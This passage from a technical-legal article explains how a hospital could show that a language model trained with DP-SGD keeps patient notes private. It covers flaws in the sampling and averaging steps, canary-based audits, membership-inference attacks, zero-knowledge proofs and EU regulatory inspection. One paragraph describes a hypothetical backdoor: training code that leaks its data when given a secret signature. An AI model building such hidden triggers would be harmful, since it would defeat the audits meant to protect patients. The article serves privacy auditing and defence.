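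Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including Google's JAX-Privacy. That is a good reason for a hospital to use one of these libraries instead of writing its own code. But it doesn't prove the libraries are free of bugs, because the tool can only find errors that show up on the datasets somebody tries.

### Shuffled batches and a leaky average

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that leading implementations of DP-SGD often shuffle the data but report ε as though they had used Poisson sampling, which produces the independent random batches that the standard proof assumes.

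In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared Poisson sampling with shuffling for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ at one in a million. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Ignoring δ, an attacker's odds could rise by a factor of about 7 with Poisson sampling and more than 59,000 with shuffling. At σ = 1.3, the two values of ε are 0.031 and 0.26, so a developer who shuffles but reports the Poisson value still reports an ε that is far too low, although the real guarantee remains strong.

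Shuffling is weaker than Poisson sampling because every record appears exactly once per pass. If an attacker can tell that a man's notes weren't in most of the batches, the attacker knows they were in one of the others. With Poisson sampling, his notes might not be in any batch, so ruling out some batches doesn't show whether they were in the rest.

These are worst-case figures, and a real model may leak much less. But a developer that shuffles its data can't use the Poisson figure as proof of privacy. In *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a Google team found that the gap persists over several passes through the data, and described a practical way to do Poisson sampling on large datasets. Google used that approach for VaultGemma.

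A second mismatch occurs at the end of the noise step, when DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size. The division is harmless if the developer sets that size without looking at the data. But Opacus, Meta's library for private training, calculates it from the number of records, which is secret under the add-or-remove rule.

Suppose adding a man's file raises the number of patients from 1,000 to 1,001. Because the noise is divided by the number of patients, the noise on every weight becomes about 0.1% smaller. Nobody could detect that change in one weight, but if the model has ten million weights, an attacker who knows all the other records can measure the spread of the noise to within about 0.02%, which is precise enough to tell whether the man's file was in the training data.

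Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, audited four published training methods on small datasets and found that all four leaked more than the standard proof allows. Cebere and colleagues found the same flaw in Opacus and consider it a violation for small datasets, since the leak shrinks as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee can be significantly weaker even for large datasets. The hospital can avoid the problem without settling this disagreement, either by choosing a fixed divisor in advance or by stating its guarantee under the replacement rule, where the number of patients is public.

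### From a successful attack to a lower bound on ε

In a privacy audit, the auditor plants test examples, called canaries, and tries to tell from the model whether they were in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used one image of a digit, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner to make it stand out. They trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained on the image whenever its error on the image was below a set threshold.

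Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can do. If TPR is the share of models trained with the image that the attack flags, and FPR is the share of the other models that it flags, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Tramèr and colleagues used this formula as follows:

1. **Count.** The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it, which gives rates of 4.922% and 0.174%.
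2. **Allow for luck.** A standard statistical method shows that the true rates are almost certainly above 4.491% and below 0.274%.
3. **Divide.** Subtracting δ gives 0.04491 − 0.00001 = 0.0449, and 0.0449 / 0.00274 is about 16.4.
4. **Take the logarithm.** The natural logarithm of 16.4 is about 2.8.

If the claimed ε of 0.21 had been right, an attack that wrongly flagged 0.174% of the models could have correctly flagged at most about 0.22%. The probability that the result is due to luck is below one in ten billion. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

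*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) adds a second formula, which uses the attack's rates of correct and incorrect "absent" results. The auditor keeps the higher bound. For the digit models, the second formula gives only about 0.04, but it can give the higher bound when an attack is good at detecting absence.

The canary has to match the unit of privacy. If the hospital promises to protect each patient, it should plant an invented patient's whole file, because planting one invented note would test only the weaker promise to protect each note.

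An audit that finds no violation doesn't confirm that the training was differentially private. The guarantee must hold for every possible example, and testing a different image or using a better attack might have revealed a violation.

### Auditing with one training run

A hospital can't train a large language model 1,000 times, but *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to get a valid bound from a single run by planting many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and scores each canary for signs that the model was trained on it. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may decline to guess about the rest.

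If δ is negligible, the probability that each guess is right is at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2. Suppose the hospital's auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. At 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least 83.6%, so ε is at least ln(0.836 / 0.164), or about 1.6. This is compatible with the hospital's claim of ε = 2. If the lower bound were 2.5, the hospital would have to withdraw the claim and look for the bug.

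The number of guesses limits what an audit can detect. Even if all 100 guesses were right, the audit would show only that ε is at least about 3.5. To refute a claim of ε = 8 at the same confidence, the auditor would need about 8,900 guesses, all of them correct. Audits are therefore much better at exposing false claims of strong privacy (small ε) than of weak privacy (large ε).

Steinke and colleagues tested an image model with a proved ε of 4 and obtained a lower bound of 1.8. The auditor could see the weights at every step of training, and the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The true ε is between 1.8 and 4. The gap may exist because the proof is looser than necessary or because the attack is too weak.

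Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that even the best one-run audit can miss serious leaks in three situations:

- The program exposes only a few people. If it publishes one random patient's record, the auditor learns nothing about the other canaries and has to guess.
- The program leaks badly but rarely, and the one run happens to be a good one.
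- The effects of different canaries blend together, so that the auditor can't separate them.

The first situation is the most troubling under EU law, because the EDPB requires protection for every individual. Training the model repeatedly with and without one well-chosen canary can reveal all three kinds of leak, given enough runs, but it requires the heavy computation that one-run auditing was meant to avoid. A sensible compromise is to run the repeated test on a small model that uses the same code, and the one-run test on the full-size model.

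Recent research has tried to make audits based on a single training run more informative. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the fact that the combined score of the canaries approximately follows a bell curve, which allows a more precise calculation. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easy to detect but disturb each other less. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits based only on a model's outputs give much lower bounds than audits with access to the training process, so output-only audits may understate the risk.

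For language models, the auditor also has to decide how unusual the canaries should be. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), unusual text is better for measuring the worst case, while text that resembles the real data can better reassure people whose data are ordinary. The paper generates canaries by having a language model write with more randomness than usual. Developers can also read invented text without seeing anyone's private data.

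A hospital may not want notes from invented patients (canaries) in the training data of a model that helps with diagnosis. It could instead train two models with the same code and settings, add the canaries to only one, audit that one, and release the other. The audit would then be evidence about the software, not about the released weights. The audited model would also have learned from the real notes, so the hospital should keep it secret or add its privacy loss to the total.

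### Why a failed attack on a language model is weak evidence

The hospital should also attack the model it intends to release. Recovering a patient's diagnosis would disprove the claim of anonymity, but failed attacks would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several membership inference attacks on open models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. The paper attributes this partly to very large training sets that the models see only about once, and partly to overlap between texts. A news report outside the training data may share many phrases with one inside it, so it is hard to say what counts as new.

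Some attacks that try to identify a model's training texts had seemed to work because the known training texts were older than the texts used for comparison. In that case, an attack can succeed by recognising a text's date. A hospital could make the same mistake by comparing notes from 2024, which it used in training, with notes from 2026, which it didn't. To avoid this, it should set aside a random sample of patients before training and use their notes for comparison.

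Hayes and colleagues built more effective attacks from thousands of comparison models. A hospital can't build that many models at the scale of a large language model, so a regulator should ask which attacks the hospital ran and how much computing it used. The hospital also has to test for extraction, because Hayes and colleagues found it to be uncorrelated with membership inference.

Average results can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attacker can always tell whether 10 of the 10,000 patients were in the data, but can only guess about the other 9,990. The 10 exposed patients would probably be those with the rarest illnesses. The attack's average accuracy would be 50.05%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

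*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined five defences that don't use differential privacy. Earlier evaluations had underestimated their leakage by about a factor of ten, because they used weak attacks and didn't measure leakage for the most vulnerable examples. None of the five could compete with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, even though its ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

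This supports using DP-SGD even where a small ε would reduce accuracy too much. The hospital's evidence would then come from attacks, and it should report how well they worked against the patients most at risk. It should also report the share of patients an attack correctly identifies while wrongly identifying very few others, because an attacker who is certain about ten people can do more harm than one whose guesses about everyone are only slightly better than chance.

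*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes a way for outsiders to test a released model without the developer's cooperation, using only public material. The tester needs to know from another source which texts were in the training data. Finding this out is possible for some models trained on public web collections, but hardly possible for one trained on confidential notes.

### Proving the training to an outsider

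All of this assumes that the hospital is honest. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that no amount of outside testing can verify a differential privacy guarantee if the developer wants to cheat. The developer could write a program that behaves privately unless its input contains a secret digital signature, in which case it returns the training data. Nobody without the signing key could trigger this behaviour or find out that it exists.

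An outsider therefore needs evidence about the training itself. Cryptographers have a tool for this, called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data they used. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, applied it to DP-SGD in three stages:

1. The developer commits to its dataset. This works like putting the data in a sealed envelope that the auditor can't open and the developer can't change.
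2. The developer and the auditor each contribute a random number. Together these determine all the randomness in training, so the developer can't pick unusually small noise.
3. The developer trains the model and proves that it clipped every gradient, added the right noise and updated the weights correctly.

With this system, a developer could train an image classifier to 91% accuracy with a certified ε of 0.55, but training took about 100 hours. The classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, and it worked on features that a network pretrained on public images had extracted. An ordinary computer can train such a model in minutes.

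Later systems are faster or can handle larger models. Bell and colleagues reduced the time for a simple digit classifier to 3 hours on a laptop. Their method suits problems where the error has a single lowest point, unlike in language models, because checking that a solution is near that point takes less work than finding it.

In *VeriDP*, Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026) produced proofs for a neural network with 11 million weights. Anyone can check the final proof in about 5 milliseconds, but creating it took 86 minutes on one processor core, and it covered only 20 batches. At that speed, creating a proof for 100,000 steps, the length of VaultGemma's training, would take about 300 days even for the small network, and VaultGemma has about 90 times as many weights. Better hardware would help, but the method is far from practical for a language model.

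A successful proof would also leave several questions open. The proof that Shamsabadi and colleagues designed does not check the formula that converts the settings into ε. Their system also shuffles the data, so its certificates are subject to the problem that Chua's team identified, although Shamsabadi and colleagues say that using Poisson sampling instead would add negligible overhead. More generally, Cebere and colleagues point out that these proofs show that the software followed the agreed method, but not that the method is private.

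The proof's largest gap concerns the data. A developer could alter the records before cryptographically committing to them, for instance by copying details from one patient's file into another's. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule this out. The proof also can't show that each record contains everything about one patient, that the hospital was allowed to use the notes, or that it counted the privacy loss from earlier trial runs on the same data.

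Protected hardware, like the kind Google uses for Gboard, is an alternative that takes fewer resources. The chip can sign a statement of which program it ran, so an outsider can compare that program with published code. The outsider still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security, and the same questions about the data remain.

### What regulators can inspect, and against what standard

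Regulators can demand access, so they don't depend on cryptography. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a controller to hand over any information it needs, carry out an audit, and inspect the premises and equipment. The authority could obtain the hospital's training code, settings and notes, and have an expert run the code again with planted patient records. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, national authorities will also be able to inspect the training data of high-risk systems, and the source code if other checks aren't enough.

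An authority could use these powers to find most of the errors described above, but it would need specialists and computing time. If it receives only a summary reporting ε = 2, it has no practical way to tell a correct implementation from a flawed one such as Backpropagation Clipping.

Technical standards don't yet give authorities a test to apply. ISO/IEC 20889, from 2018, describes differential privacy as one of several ways to measure how well data are de-identified, but it doesn't set a maximum ε or explain how to audit a trained model. ISO/IEC 27559, from 2022, sets out how an organisation should manage the risk of re-identification, but leaves the organisation to choose the threshold. The European standards bodies are still working on standards for the AI Act. No harmonised standard appears to specify a privacy audit for DP-SGD, so a developer can't rely on one to show that it complies.

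No EU data protection authority appears to have published a decision on whether a differential privacy guarantee is grounds for treating a trained model as anonymous. The first developer to argue that it is will have to persuade a regulator with its own evidence, and can expect questions about the unit of privacy and the software as well as ε.

### An evidence file for the hospital

The table sets out what the hospital could assemble today to support ε = 2 per patient, and the gap that each item leaves.

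| Item in the file | What it supports | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The values of ε and δ, the unit, the neighbour rule and the full calculation, including trial runs | The strength of the guarantee on paper | No EU authority has said which values are enough |
| A list linking each note to a patient, with a search for mentions in relatives' files | That the unit covers everything about each person | A missed mention makes the real bound weaker |
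| The source of the notes, the legal basis and the impact assessment | That the hospital was allowed to train on them | Differential privacy can't help if this is missing |
| The exact software version, the sampling method, the divisor and logs of each run | That the training matched the proof | An outsider has to trust the logs |
| Tests of the code on datasets that differ by one patient | That the code has no common bugs | The tests may miss unusual ones |
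| Repeated audits of a small model and a one-run audit of a full-size twin | That nobody found ε above 2 | Neither can show that ε is at most 2 |
| Extraction and membership inference attacks on the released weights, with results for the patients most at risk | Resistance to known attacks | Someone may invent a better attack |
| What Meta has disclosed about Llama 3's training data | Which people the guarantee leaves out | The weights may contain their personal data |
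| Accuracy with and without DP-SGD, for each patient group | That the choice of ε was reasonable | The hospital still has to justify the trade-off |
| A report by an independent expert who could run the code | That someone else checked the main claims | No recognised certificate exists |

The gap for Llama 3 is the most serious if the hospital wants to call the published weights anonymous, because nothing it does to its own patients' notes can close it. If the hospital claims only that the model reveals very little about any one patient, the weakest points are the link between notes and people and whether the software matches the proof, and the hospital can do something about both.

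A developer has to start preparing this evidence before training. Once the model is trained, the developer can't add canaries (made-up records used to test for memorization) to the data it learned from, hold out patients whose records were already used, or reconstruct trial runs that the team forgot to record.

The hospital should restrict access to the file and give outsiders a version with only the totals. The file lists the patients whom an attack identified most easily, so it is health data and would be more useful to an attacker than the model.
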